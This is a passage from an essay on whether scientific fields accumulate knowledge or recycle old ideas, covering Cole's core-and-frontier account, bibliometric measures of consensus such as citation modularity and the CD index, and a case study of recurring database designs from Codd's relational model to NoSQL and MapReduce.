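The newest papers in physics also contain plenty of disagreement. Stephen Cole (1994), in an essay reprinted in *What's Wrong with Sociology?*, reconciles this with the impression that physicists agree by dividing a science's knowledge into a core and a research frontier. The core is the few theories, methods and model solutions that nearly everyone in the field accepts as true and important, such as quantum mechanics in physics or James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA in biochemistry. The frontier is all newly produced work. Researchers ignore most of it and discard most of the rest as wrong, and only a tiny share ever enters the core.

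Cole's evidence suggests that the natural and social sciences look much the same at the frontier. Reviewers of grant applications to the US National Science Foundation and of journal manuscripts disagreed as often in the natural sciences as in the social sciences. The fields differ in their core, which he thinks sociology almost entirely lacks. To support this, he compares introductory textbooks. A physics text has about 100 references, mostly to old work, and covers nearly the same material as one from 20 years earlier. A sociology text usually has more than 800, the great majority to fairly recent work, and the material has changed substantially over the same period. Physics texts also overlap with one another much more than sociology texts do. Cole concludes that physics students learn the core, while sociology students learn whatever is currently at the frontier.

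If he is right, the amount of argument in a field's latest papers is poor evidence of whether the field accumulates knowledge. A better guide is how much newcomers have to learn before they join the argument. A newcomer cannot build a career on rediscovering a result that every undergraduate knows. In a field with a large core of such results, old positions should return mainly at the frontier, while most earlier results stay in use. In a field with almost no core, an older colleague's memory may be the only thing that prevents a forgotten idea from being rediscovered.

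Cole's definition of progress is less useful for detecting a cycle, however. He says that a field progresses if it has a core and adds new knowledge to it, and that the core is what the community currently believes, whether or not it is true. He also suggests that replacing parts of the core quickly and by common consent may be a sign of progress. A field that agreed to replace theory A with theory B, and a generation later agreed to go back to A, could therefore pass his test both times. To rule out such a cycle, one would also have to check what the field retained at each change.

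One explanation for why sociology has no core, which Cole attributes to the theorist Walter Wallace among others, is that sociologists do not follow the methods of natural science or even agree on how to define their terms. Wallace proposed to begin with "social phenomenon", which he defined roughly as any regular, non-random coincidence in the behaviour of two or more organisms. Cole objects that this covers almost anything. Shared definitions are also of little use without real agreement. Sociologists might agree to call norms rules that regulate behaviour, and some of them would still think that norms have little influence on what people do.

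Cole adds that Wallace has taken his picture of natural science from philosophers who said how scientists ought to work. The sociologist Harry Collins (not the Collins who made the argument about instruments) and others found that natural scientists repeat each other's experiments much less often than those philosophers assumed. Cole grants that experiments make it easier to accumulate knowledge, but they are not essential. Biologists accept the theory of evolution as true and important although it does not rest on experiments.

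Cole's own explanation has two parts. The first is that sociologists study things that often change faster than anyone can describe them adequately, while physicists study things that, as far as anyone knows, never change. An atom has the same structure today as it did a million years ago, and in every country. The second is that sociologists more often choose problems and solutions for what he calls non-cognitive reasons, such as their political importance. They also take part in the social life they study.

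Cole predicts from this that, within the natural sciences, a core should be easier to build in physics than in ecology, where the phenomena change over time, or in genetics, where the results matter politically. Medicine, agricultural science and fisheries science should also have more trouble than physics, because some of their most interesting problems are specific to particular times and places. A much older hypothesis leads to a similar ranking. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) describes it as the idea that researchers find it harder to agree as they move from simple and general phenomena to complex and particular ones. Several groups have tried to check this with publication statistics. The two ideas differ over subjects that are complicated but stable, such as the chemistry of proteins. Cole should expect a core to form there, while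 the older hypothesis implies that agreement should be difficult.

Test results can also become less relevant when the subject changes. A measurement of an atom stays relevant indefinitely, but an accurate study of how voters respond to newspapers may be little help in understanding voters who no longer read them. The same happens in technology when prices, equipment or users' needs change. Engineers may be right to return to a design they rejected under conditions that no longer hold, though outsiders could easily mistake this for cycling.

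### Room to grow

Abbott expects well-funded fields to differentiate and poor ones to recycle old oppositions, which suggests that testing may have little to do with whether a field cycles. If funding were the whole explanation, physicists would begin to revive old positions after a long period of cuts, and a rich discipline would have few disputes even if it could not test its claims.

Money is hard to separate from the other explanations because it also buys instruments. A wealthy field might avoid cycling because it has room for newcomers or because its laboratories keep getting new equipment. Fields that grew quickly without a productive line of instruments would be the most informative cases.

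Social science comes close to such a case. Smelser (2001), in *Social Sciences as Learning Systems*, says that specialisation there has only ever increased. Researchers still appeal to general principles such as supply and demand or social conformity, but they work in ever smaller subfields, which has added conditions to those principles and dispersed knowledge instead of unifying it. Growth of this kind can prevent disputes without resolving the disagreements behind them. In psychology, for example, behaviourists and cognitivists never agreed whether the proper subject was behaviour or the mind. They now largely belong to separate associations and divisions, where neither group has much need to answer the other.

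Differentiation can also lead to later rediscovery. Abbott notes that when a field divides, each part leaves some topics to the others. Somebody can later make a "new contribution" by bringing one of these topics back. Plentiful money therefore reduces the pressure to recycle ideas but creates more subfields in which researchers can lose track of them.

### How good tests can fail

A test may be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose engineers compare two water pumps. Pump A moves 100 litres a minute and pump B moves 80, but B is much easier to repair. They measure the flow correctly, choose A and stop working on B. Ten years later, most of the pumps have broken down, repairs have become the main expense, and a young engineer proposes a design very like B under a new name. If the new pump is easy to repair and also moves 100 litres a minute, the engineers have kept what they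 learned from A and added to it. If it moves only 80, and they have to work out again what the builders of B already knew about repairs, they have cycled.

Abbott thinks much quantitative social science has a similar limit. In his view, its usual statistical models rest on drastic and mistaken assumptions about social life, and so reveal little about causes. They do provide the information needed to decide whether and how to act. A trial of free school meals could show convincingly that more children attend school when they get lunch. That would be enough for a minister to act on, but sociologists could still disagree about whether families, individual choices or institutions explain attendance.

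Researchers may also disagree about whether anyone has carried out the right test. *Replication after Collins* (2025) describes how psychologists who repeat earlier experiments have to negotiate what counts as the same experiment and the same result, and how they depend partly on unwritten skill and judgement. When a repetition fails, a defender of the original finding can therefore say, sometimes correctly, that the second team did something different.

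Even undisputed experimental results may not build into a theory. Whiting, Evans and Watts, with several co-authors, revive a complaint by Allen Newell, a pioneer of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, who compared experimental psychology to "playing twenty questions with nature". Each answer in the game narrows the possibilities, but Newell pointed out that psychologists kept testing oppositions, such as nature versus nurture, without getting closer to a complete theory. Whiting and colleagues argue that experiments designed one at a time are incommensurable, which makes their results hard to combine. Newell's list of oppositions looks much like Abbott's, although he was describing a field full of experiments. His complaint is probably the clearest warning against assuming that a field with many tests must accumulate knowledge.

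The timing of a test matters because a doctoral student has to choose an approach long before a thirty-year study ends. Abbott's cycle takes roughly one academic generation. If decisive evidence takes longer than that, researchers will choose sides on other grounds and may switch more than once before it arrives. If the subject itself is changing, the question may no longer matter by then.

Late evidence can still end a dispute for good. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he had no convincing mechanism. Half a century later, surveys of the ocean floor gave them evidence that nobody had in Wegener's time. Cole cites the resulting theory, plate tectonics, as a case in which a new idea replaced part of a science's core very quickly. The rejected idea had returned, as in a cycle, but this time measurements from new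 instruments supported it, and geologists have not gone back to fixed continents since.

A test can also leave the general framework unchanged. In a well-known experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. The experiment is cheap, quick and easy to repeat. Many people reject offers they find unfair, which refutes a simple version of economic theory in which people care only about their own money. Economists could still add a taste for fairness to individuals' wants and keep the framework in which social outcomes come from individuals pursuing their own goals. They learned something about bargaining, but a sociologist who thinks society shapes those goals has no more reason to concede than before.

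Natural scientists also make adjustments, as chemists did when they proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. But a theory that implies exact numbers for many phenomena is hard to alter in one place without spoiling its agreement with measurements elsewhere, while a loose framework can accommodate almost any result. Strong tests are therefore most likely to reach the top layer when researchers have tied their general ideas tightly to particular predictions.

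### Conditions under which cycling should be weak

New instruments and growing budgets can suspend a cycle for as long as they last. A field is better protected if its members also refute rejected positions and keep the results of the approaches they leave. Cycling should be weakest where most of these conditions hold:

- Researchers find out that they are wrong within a few years, before the next generation has to choose sides.
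- Rival groups agree in advance on what a test should measure, and it covers the qualities that each of them cares about.
- A failed prediction makes the general approach behind it costly to defend.
- Newcomers learn earlier results from textbooks, tools or working products, and so cannot earn credit by rediscovering them.
- The subject changes slowly, or researchers record the conditions under which they rejected an idea.
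- New instruments keep revealing phenomena that are more rewarding to study than old disputes.
- Money and posts grow fast enough for newcomers to open new specialties.

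## Do measurements show that some sciences cumulate more than others?

If quick tests, improving instruments and a stable subject protect a field from cycling, publications in physics and chemistry should show more agreement than those in sociology, and should keep more of their field's earlier work in use. Researchers have looked for such differences for more than fifty years by counting words, citations, pages and graphs.

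Most of the measurements started from the familiar ranking of sciences from "hard" to "soft". Shapin (2022), in *Hard science, soft science*, traces something like the modern distinction to 1945, when an American industrial engineer, Gano Dunn, used it in remarks on how manufacturers get goods to consumers. The terms were rare in print before about 1960 and most common around the 1990s. People have never agreed on what makes a science hard, and have suggested quantification, controlled experiments, predictive power, consensus and speed of change, among other things. They agree much more on the ranking, and physicists and sociologists alike put physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. A measure that reproduces this ranking matches a widely shared opinion, but that opinion may not be about which fields accumulate knowledge.

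### Agreement in the words researchers use

The earliest measures used citations. In 1970 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed an "immediacy index" based on how quickly a field stops citing its older papers. The index seemed to follow the usual ranking, but other researchers showed that it mostly reflected how fast each field's literature was growing. In a fast-growing field, a larger share of the papers available to cite are recent. Later groups measured the length of doctoral dissertations, reasoning from Kuhn that people who share a paradigm don't need to restate the fundamentals. Others measured how much of a journal's page area consists of graphs. Both measures came close to the usual ranking, but neither captures how fast a field makes discoveries.

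Evans and colleagues tried to measure agreement and discovery together. They took a random 5 per cent sample of the articles published from 1991 to 2011 in journals of eight disciplines, almost 168,000 articles in all, and calculated three scores from the titles and abstracts.

The consensus score measures how unevenly a discipline uses its vocabulary. Researchers who agree on questions and methods should keep using the same words for them, while rival schools use different ones. The score is 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy of the word frequencies, −Σ p log p, p is each word's share of the text, and H_max is the entropy if every word were equally common. A field that used only four words, all equally often, would score 0. If one word made up 70 per cent of the text and the others 10 per cent each, the score would be 0.32.

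For the other two scores, they divided the articles into seven three-year periods and compared each period with the one before. Rapid discovery is the share of the vocabulary that changes, counting each word once however often it appears. If two periods use 100 different words each and have 60 in common, the score is 0.4. Stability measures how similar the two periods' vocabularies are, giving more weight to frequent words. Cole pictures a science as having an agreed core behind a disputed frontier. On that view, a science with a strong paradigm should score high on both measures, because its main terms stay the same while researchers at the frontier keep introducing and dropping new ones.

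On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on consensus, stability and rapid discovery. The consensus scores followed the conventional ranking, with economics and psychology ahead of sociology and political science. Physics scored highest on stability, followed by chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. Rapid discovery matched the conventional ranking least well. Chemistry came first, biology was also ahead of physics, and sociologists and political scientists changed their vocabulary faster than economists and psychologists.

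Evans and colleagues suggest that economics is so stable because economists increasingly use mathematical models and keep themselves apart from other social scientists. If so, a shared technique can stabilise a field's language whether or not its members have settled what is true. Chemistry's lead may also arise simply because chemists have to name the new compounds they make. In the last period, the chemistry sample contained about 36,000 different words, compared with about 27,000 in the longer physics sample. Mathematics scores like the natural sciences, although mathematicians run few experiments. Their proofs are at least as strict as experiments, so the results fit an explanation based on strict checking better than one based on experiments in particular.

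The differences in stability are small in absolute terms, since all eight disciplines scored about 0.95 or more out of 1. Some of the differences may also come from sample size. For the last period, the physics sample had almost a million words and the political science sample about 60,000. Word frequencies vary more by chance in a small sample, which lowers the similarity between periods even if the field has not changed. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples, and with phrases as well as single words, which makes a sampling accident less likely. The high correlation they report between consensus and stability rests on eight points that fall into two groups, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

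### How concepts join into larger structures

Counting words doesn't show how researchers combine them. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, mapped these combinations in 2.6 million abstracts. About 583,000 came from American Physical Society journals from 1965 to 2016, and about two million from social science journals from 1992 onwards. A program linked noun phrases, such as "social capital", that appeared in the same abstract. It then identified cores, which are sets of concepts with many links to one another, and the peripheral concepts that link mainly to a core. Core concepts tended to be general, such as "vaccination", and peripheral ones more specific, such as "diastolic blood pressure".

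Kedrick and colleagues tracked three quantities from year to year. The first, churn, is the share of this year's core concepts that were not in the core last year. If seven of this year's ten core concepts were also in last year's core, churn is 0.3. The second is the fraction of all concepts that belonged to a core, and the third is the number of separate cores in each subfield.

Physics and the social sciences changed in much the same way on the first two measures. Churn fell by 16 to 32 per cent in the three areas of physics and by 18 to 33 per cent in the three areas of social science, and the cores shrank relative to the periphery in both. This looks like the pattern of a field that keeps a settled set of general ideas and works out the details around them, roughly as Kuhn describes normal science. It is not what we would expect if the social sciences kept replacing their central ideas.

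The number of cores fell in psychology and economics but rose in physics. The average subfield went from about 205 cores to 97 in psychology and related fields, and from about 208 to 165 in economics and related fields. Sociology and its neighbours stayed near 200. In the area of physics with the largest increase, the average rose from 37 to 130. Kuhn's account of a mature science with one shared paradigm would suggest the reverse. However, most of the new cores in physics were small, and concepts in both physics and the social sciences became more concentrated around a few large cores. Physicists may have been opening new specialties without giving up their common foundation, which Abbott would call differentiation.

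Among 3,226 physics abstracts that commented on earlier work, those from subfields with fewer cores contained more words such as "agree" and "compatible". But physicists often use "agreement" to mean that a simulation matched an experiment, not that two groups of researchers came to hold the same view.

The comparison is more reliable for trends than for levels, because the two databases cover different periods and the "physical sciences" here are all physics. Kedrick and colleagues also removed every concept that appeared in more than 1 per cent of abstracts, to exclude stock scientific phrases. This may have removed some of the ideas that everyone in a field takes for granted, which is what Cole meant by a core. A core of frequently combined concepts also need not contain agreed results. In the 2010 map of women's studies, most concepts gathered around two large cores, one humanistic and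 one biomedical. Researchers in each may have shared a settled vocabulary but still disagreed about how to study the subject.

### What citations reveal when a dispute ends

Whole disciplines are too large to show how a particular disagreement closes. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, followed single questions, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer. They wanted a procedure that needs no expert judgement, so that opinions about who was right could not influence the result. They borrowed the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of a black box, a claim that scientists accept as fact and use without reopening the arguments behind it. While two camps disagree, each should mostly cite its own members. As they come to agree, papers should cite work from both, and the division should matter less to the citation network as a whole.

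The first step is a keyword search for papers on the question. The researcher links each paper to the ones it cites and divides the literature into overlapping periods. For each period, a program then looks for communities, groups of papers with many links inside the group and few to the rest. The strength of the division is its modularity:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside one group, and d is the number of link ends attached to that group's papers. L/m is the share of links that stay inside the group, and (d/2m)² is the share expected if the same link ends were joined at random. If Q is near zero, papers cite their own group about as often as they would by chance.

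Suppose a literature has six papers in two groups of three. Each paper is linked to the other two in its group, which makes three links per group, and one more link joins the groups. The network has seven links, and each group has seven link ends, so Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. If four links join the groups instead of one, the links within each group stay the same, but the groups are much less separate. The network then has ten links, and each group has ten link ends, so Q for the same division falls to 2 × [3/10 − (10/20)²] = 0.10.

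Q also depends on the size of the network, so Shwed and Bearman divide it by the logarithm of the number of papers. This makes periods of different size easier to compare, but the scaled score can fall just because the literature grows. If a literature grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000 and Q stays the same, the score falls by a quarter, because the logarithm rises from 3 to 4. A modest fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that anyone in a fast-growing literature has changed their mind.

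Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, distinguish three paths that a literature can take. On the spiral path, researchers quickly turn recent answers into new questions. An early rivalry ends, researchers move on to secondary problems, and a growing number of papers link back to a common core, which keeps modularity low. Their example is climate change research. On the cyclical path, a literature stagnates around old questions, as research on smoking did in the 1950s. On the flat path, researchers hold their position and keep answering irrelevant criticism from outside science. Research on vaccines and autism followed this path, with scientists continuing to test for a link because outside critics still alleged one.

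"Cyclical" has a narrower meaning here than "cycling" does in Abbott's model. The smoking researchers kept arguing over one question, whereas Abbott's sociologists leave a position and return to it a generation later. The causes may also differ. Tobacco companies had a financial interest in keeping the question open, while Abbott attributes cycling to young academics looking for positions that no one else holds. The smoking dispute also ended, because the evidence that smoking causes cancer became overwhelming.

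Research in social science can also follow the spiral path. When the US Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage in 2013, lawyers and scholars disagreed about whether social scientists had reached a consensus on how the children of same-sex couples fare. *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (Adams and Light, 2015) applied the procedure to more than 19,000 publications. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply over about ten years and then stayed low.

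Modularity does not measure what researchers had come to agree on, so adams and Light also read the most cited tenth of the papers from several periods. The early studies interviewed small samples and had mixed results. Around 1990, researchers increasingly compared lesbian mothers with other single parents, to separate the effects of a parent's sexuality from those of a family breaking up, and began to find no differences. By 2000 most of the leading papers agreed that there were none. Because the keyword search had also picked up irrelevant papers, adams and Light repeated the analysis on three smaller sets linked by citation to the legal briefs and a medical statement on the question. They found the same pattern, though the consensus came later in the sets closest to those documents.

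Social scientists had separated two possible causes and built on the result, so they made cumulative progress on a politically important question. This is consistent with Abbott's model because the question was narrow and nobody had to give up a general framework to accept the answer.

### Citing an opponent

The sharpest criticism of Shwed and Bearman's method is that it counts every citation as a positive tie, although researchers sometimes cite a paper in order to attack it. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) make this criticism in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*. When they extended the measure to allow for negative ties, they found that a small proportion of negative ties, of the kind common in science, was enough to change the communities significantly.

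In the six-paper example, the division scores 0.10 even if three of the four links between the groups are attacks, the same as if the groups agreed. Two camps that argue constantly might therefore seem closer to consensus than two that ignore each other.

Missing citations are also ambiguous. Bruggeman and colleagues doubt that researchers who don't cite each other necessarily disagree, and their results suggest that the communities in scientific networks are specialised subfields. If so, the method cannot distinguish between Abbott's two kinds of division, disputes between rivals and the peaceful growth of specialties.

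Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the procedure. They also called the proposed improvement self-defeating, because deciding which citations are hostile requires expert judgement, which brings in the bias the procedure was meant to avoid.

The reply is a fair defence of leaving the citations unlabelled if the aim is to treat both sides of a live controversy alike, but it is a weaker answer to the point about specialties. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, gives the critics some support. In its networks, which linked articles that cited the same earlier work, modularity generally rose over two decades in which the field advanced rapidly. It dropped sharply in both journals around 1999, when they began to attach discipline-like labels to their articles. If modularity measured disagreement,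 the drop would mean that scientists had come to agree, and a change in how editors labelled papers is unlikely to have caused that. The rise is easier to explain as researchers settling into specialties.

The search for communities can also find meaningless groups, because the program tries many ways of dividing a network and keeps the one with the highest modularity. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* points out that this happens even in networks whose links are random. A single high score is therefore poor evidence of rivalry. A large, lasting fall in the score is more persuasive, especially when someone has also read the papers, as adams and Light did.

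### A slope more than a cliff

Studies of whole disciplines mostly find that physics and sociology differ, but they give less support to a clean break between natural and social science. Fanelli and Glänzel compared nearly 30,000 papers from twelve disciplines on features that earlier studies had linked to scholarly consensus. In almost all their tests, the biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences. Biological fields usually considered softer fell between molecular biology and the social sciences. If experiments or mathematics sharply divided the sciences, the scores should have jumped at some point in this sequence.

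The sciences may also differ less in the consistency of their results than the ranking suggests. In 1987 the statistician Larry Hedges compared how well repeated studies agree in particle physics and in psychology. After allowing for each study's margin of error, he found the physicists' results not much more consistent. Physicists who measure a particle's mass to several digits can disagree, relative to their margins of error, about as much as psychologists whose estimates are far rougher. The finding counts against the idea that social scientists cannot repeat their results, but it does not resolve Newell's complaint that psychologists' results were not adding up to a theory.

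Abbott uses biology as his model of a discipline that grows by differentiation, but biology also has at least one lasting opposition. *Structural Power and Epistemologies in the Scientific Field* reports that functional and evolutionary biologists remained divided throughout the second half of the twentieth century. Roughly, functional biologists ask how an organism works, and evolutionary biologists ask how it came to be that way. The study attributes the lasting divide to unequal resources between professors on the two sides. Biologists still learned a great deal in those decades, so a field can accumulate knowledge while an old opposition remains unresolved.

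Careers also influence what life scientists study. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined what happens to a field after an eminent life scientist dies unexpectedly early. The scientist's former collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, and an unusually large share of the outsiders' papers became highly cited. Planck's remark that new ideas win when their opponents die evidently has some truth in it, even where laboratory tests are routine. The newcomers drew on different earlier literature from the incumbents, but they weren't necessarily reviving abandoned approaches. So the study is better evidence that leading scientists can keep others out of a field than that fields return to old ideas.

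### Can a score identify a break with the past?

The CD index is meant to detect breaks by scoring individual papers. Suppose that, of ten later papers, six cite only the paper being scored, two cite both that paper and the work it built on, and two cite only the older work. The score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, which would make the paper moderately disruptive. Newig and colleagues recount that Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that such scores had been falling in every broad area of science, and concluded that progress was slowing.

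Newig and colleagues think this conclusion equates progress with making earlier work obsolete. They cite an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, most of them Nobel-level, which found that virtually all developed cumulatively. That share may be somewhat too high, since prize committees seldom honour discoveries that later research did not build on. Still, if the most celebrated discoveries mostly extended earlier work, a falling disruption score could mean that researchers are building more on one another's work.

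The score is hardest to interpret in pluralist fields, where several schools work side by side. A scholar may cite a recent book from another school but ignore the tradition behind it, through unfamiliarity or lack of interest. If enough people do this, the book's score will rise even though nobody has refuted anything. The score can also be too low, because social scientists still cite the founders of their disciplines. An original paper on social class will look less disruptive than it is if those who cite it always cite Karl Marx as well.

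Kedrick and colleagues measured innovation with the CD index and found higher scores in subfields where core concepts changed faster. They suggest that a changing core lets researchers try new combinations of ideas. But researchers who readily drop concepts may also stop citing the papers those concepts came from, so the association could just as easily reflect forgetting as discovery.

### How a revived idea would look in the data

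No study here directly measures whether researchers return to positions they had abandoned, and most would count a return under a new name as some other kind of change. Sociologists' move from "symbolic universes" to "discourse" is an example. If the first term disappeared as the second arrived, Evans and colleagues' method would count the change in vocabulary as rapid discovery. On Kedrick and colleagues' maps, "discourse" would be a new core concept and add to churn. Once the whole field had adopted the new term, a citation network might lose its divisions and appear to show a consensus.

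Kedrick and colleagues compare each year's core only with the previous year's, so a concept that was central twenty years earlier, dropped out and then returned would count as new even if it kept its old name. A word can also stay in constant use while its meaning changes, as Abbott says happened to "institution".

Evans and colleagues compared only neighbouring periods, but comparing each period with every earlier one should make some returns fairly easy to look for. A discipline whose language in the 2020s resembled that of the 1980s more than that of the 2000s would be worth investigating. The data would have to cover much more than the twenty years in their sample, which may be less than one turn of Abbott's cycle.

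Even then, a resemblance would not be conclusive. Somebody would have to read the older papers to find out why researchers dropped the idea and whether the later version solves anything the earlier one could not.

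## Why do database researchers keep reviving rejected designs?

The computer scientist Michael Stonebraker has twice reviewed past proposals in his field, databases, to see how new the later ones were. *What Goes Around Comes Around* (Stonebraker and Hellerstein, 2005) covered the first 35 years, and *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around...* (Stonebraker and Pavlo, 2024) covered the next twenty. Database designers get better empirical feedback than most researchers, because anyone can time two systems on the same task, and companies whose products disappoint publicly lose customers. Stonebraker and his co-authors still found a lot of cycling, which suggests that such feedback isn't enough to prevent it.

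### Tables and nested records

Most of the disputes are about the data model, the form in which a database presents data to programs. In the relational model, which the IBM mathematician Ted Codd proposed in 1970, all data goes into tables, and a row in one table refers to a row in another by its number. Rival models put records inside other records or connect them with pointers.

Suppose a shop has two customers. Ana has bought a kettle and a lamp, and Ben has bought a kettle. A relational database could hold this in three tables, shown here side by side:

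| Customers | Products | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Ana, Leeds | 7, kettle, 2 kg | 101, customer 1, product 7 |
| 2, Ben, York | 8, lamp, 3 kg | 102, customer 1, product 8 |
| | | 103, customer 2, product 7 |

A nested database could hold one record for each customer, with the orders inside it:

- Ana, Leeds: order 101 (kettle, 2 kg), order 102 (lamp, 3 kg)
- Ben, York: order 103 (kettle, 2 kg)

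The nested version is convenient because a program can fetch everything about Ana at once. Putting orders inside customers causes no duplication, since each order belongs to one customer. Products are a problem because many customers can buy the same one. The kettle's weight is already stored twice, and after a thousand sales it would be stored a thousand times. If a clerk corrects it in Ana's record but overlooks Ben's, the database has two weights for one kettle. The database also has nowhere to put a product that nobody has bought yet. Nesting customers inside products would store Ana's town twice instead.

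The relational version stores the weight in one row, however many kettles the shop sells. But to put Ana's orders together, the database has to match rows from different tables. This operation, called a join, takes time.

The two sides also disagreed about how programs should retrieve data. IBM's IMS, released around 1968, arranged records in trees, and programmers had to write procedures that stepped through them one at a time. Stonebraker and Hellerstein repeat a report that one IMS user needed an average of 17 test runs for each statement. In SQL, which became the standard relational language, the programmer describes the result, and a component called the optimizer works out how to get it. Users can then reorganise their storage without rewriting their programs. Codd wanted this from the start because he had seen how much time IMS programmers spent repairing programs after such changes.

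### The same argument every ten years

Codd's main opponents supported CODASYL, a committee's proposal in which records point to one another in a network. The pointers removed the duplication, but programmers had to keep track of their position in several chains of records at once. The two camps argued for much of the 1970s and held a formal debate at a conference in 1974. According to Stonebraker and Hellerstein, neither side explained itself clearly enough for the other to follow. The relational camp then built working systems and easier languages, and some CODASYL supporters designed languages that no longer required stepping through records.

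Stonebraker and Hellerstein divide the proposals up to 2005 into nine eras and find only a few basic ideas in them. The two they list as noticeably new from the previous twenty years are running program code inside the database and letting users enter data before anyone has defined its structure. The newest proposals in 2005 used XML, a format for marking up documents, and looked to them like CODASYL with a better query language. They thought many proposals came from researchers too young to have learned from the earlier discussions.

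They expected XML databases to remain a niche. If they were wrong, they wrote, the problems that had motivated Codd would return within a decade, and somebody would revive the ideas in his paper and win a Turing Award for it around 2015. XML databases did remain a niche, but in the late 2000s several companies released document databases, which store nested records in a simpler format called JSON. One of these, MongoDB, became very popular.

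Stonebraker and Pavlo consider document databases essentially the same as the object-oriented databases of the 1980s and the XML databases of the late 1990s. Each time, supporters argued that programs and tables structure data differently, so translating between them wastes effort. The main counterarguments, including the one about duplicated data, date from the 1970s.

Document databases belonged to a wider movement called NoSQL. Its promoters told developers that SQL and joins were slow, and that most applications did not need transactions. A transaction is a group of changes, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another, that the database makes either completely or not at all. By the end of the 2010s, almost every NoSQL system had added a language like SQL, and MongoDB added SQL to its cloud service in 2021. Many of these systems also added transactions, because customers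 turned out to need them.

### A test that did not end the dispute

MapReduce, which Google built in 2003 to process its copy of the web, was a different kind of challenge. The programmer writes two functions, Map and Reduce. To count the links to every web page, for example, Map reads each page and outputs the address each link points to, along with the number 1. The system sends all the entries for one address to the same machine, where Reduce adds them up. The system also spreads the work over many machines and recovers when some fail. Yahoo developed an open-source version, Hadoop, which other companies adopted in the late 2000s.

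*A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis* (Pavlo, Paulson and colleagues, 2009) compared Hadoop with two relational systems on the same tasks. With 100 machines, the relational systems were 3.1 to 6.5 times faster on a range of analyses. The gap was largest on a task where Hadoop had to read an entire very large table, while the databases used an index to find the dates they needed. When the researchers added columns to their data partway through, they had to revise and retest their MapReduce programs, but their SQL still worked, as Codd's 1970 argument implied it should.

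But Hadoop was easier to set up, and it loaded data up to three times faster than one database and almost 20 times faster than the other. It could recover from a fault mid-job, which most parallel databases could not. It also beat both databases at counting links, the sort of work Google had designed MapReduce for.

Each side could therefore choose the measurements that suited it. Dean and Ghemawat (2010) replied for Google in *MapReduce* that its programmers had written more than 10,000 different MapReduce programs. They stressed that the system worked with many kinds of storage and handled faults well in large jobs. Stonebraker and Pavlo concede that a reader of both sides' papers could reasonably have concluded there was room for both kinds of system.

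Experience with MapReduce did more to end the dispute. Google soon moved its web index off MapReduce because it wanted to update the index continuously, and MapReduce worked only in batches. In June 2014, Urs Hölzle, Google's head of technical infrastructure, said "we don't really use MapReduce anymore" (BigDATAwire, 2014). He thought it was great for simple jobs but too cumbersome for long chains of them. Stonebraker (2014) remarked in *Hadoop at a Crossroads?* that other companies were adopting Hadoop about five years after Google had moved on. Many of them spent heavily on Hadoop but found little use for it, and the Hadoop market collapsed.

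Google rejected MapReduce, but it did not accept its critics' whole case or return to relational databases. It moved its web index to BigTable, another of its non-relational systems, and according to Google's *Sneak peek* (2014), the processing service it announced that June had evolved from MapReduce.

### How well does Abbott's model fit?

Much of this history looks like Abbott's account of sociology. Old positions return under new names, and the opposition between camps reappears within each camp, a pattern Abbott calls a fractal distinction. In the 1980s, for example, relational researchers proposed adding sets and pointers to their tables, and XML's supporters later gave their nested records a query language much like SQL. Careers also matter. Stonebraker and Pavlo complain that many technology companies promote engineers for building new internal systems even when existing ones would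 do.

Absorption is just as easy to find:

| Challenger | What it offered | What relational systems took over |
|---|---|---|
| Document databases | Nested records in JSON | A JSON data type and operations, in the SQL standard from 2016 |
| MapReduce | Large jobs spread over many cheap machines | Some of its methods for scaling up and surviving faults |
| Graph databases | Queries that follow chains of links, such as friends of friends | Graph queries, in the SQL standard from 2023 |
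| Vector databases | Searches for texts or images with similar meanings | Vector indexes, in many of the major products by the end of 2023 |

But in Abbott's cycle the winners end up defending what they once attacked, and the field's centre moves. In databases, the relational model has stayed at the centre since the 1980s. Challengers keep reviving similar designs, and developers of relational systems adopt whatever proves useful without abandoning the relational model.

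Relational systems have also improved. In the 2000s they could not easily spread a busy website's transactions over many machines. NoSQL systems could handle the load, but most gave up transactions to do it. Newer relational systems such as CockroachDB handle the load and keep transactions. Vendors of databases for business analysis have changed from storing tables row by row to column by column, so a query that needs two columns does not have to read all fifty in a table. Users gained speed without giving up SQL. Judged by what it has retained, database technology as a whole has made cumulative progress, even though many of the proposals were repetitive.

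Forgetting explains NoSQL less completely than Stonebraker and his co-authors suggest. NoSQL developers had a real problem, which Kuhn would call an anomaly, because older systems could not handle large websites. They also had not forgotten SQL, since they named their movement in opposition to it. They may not have known the arguments of the 1970s, but neither of Stonebraker's surveys shows what they had read.

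The timing of feedback probably explains more. A developer learns within minutes that a document database is easy to start using, because there are no tables to define first. Problems from inconsistent copies or missing transactions appear months or years later, perhaps after the developer has left. Pavlo and colleagues saw this on a small scale when Hadoop was quicker to get running but needed more repairs once the data changed. Stonebraker and Pavlo now advise relational vendors to make the first few minutes of use easier, in effect admitting that the challengers were right about something the relational side had neglected.

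### Interested historians and powerful buyers

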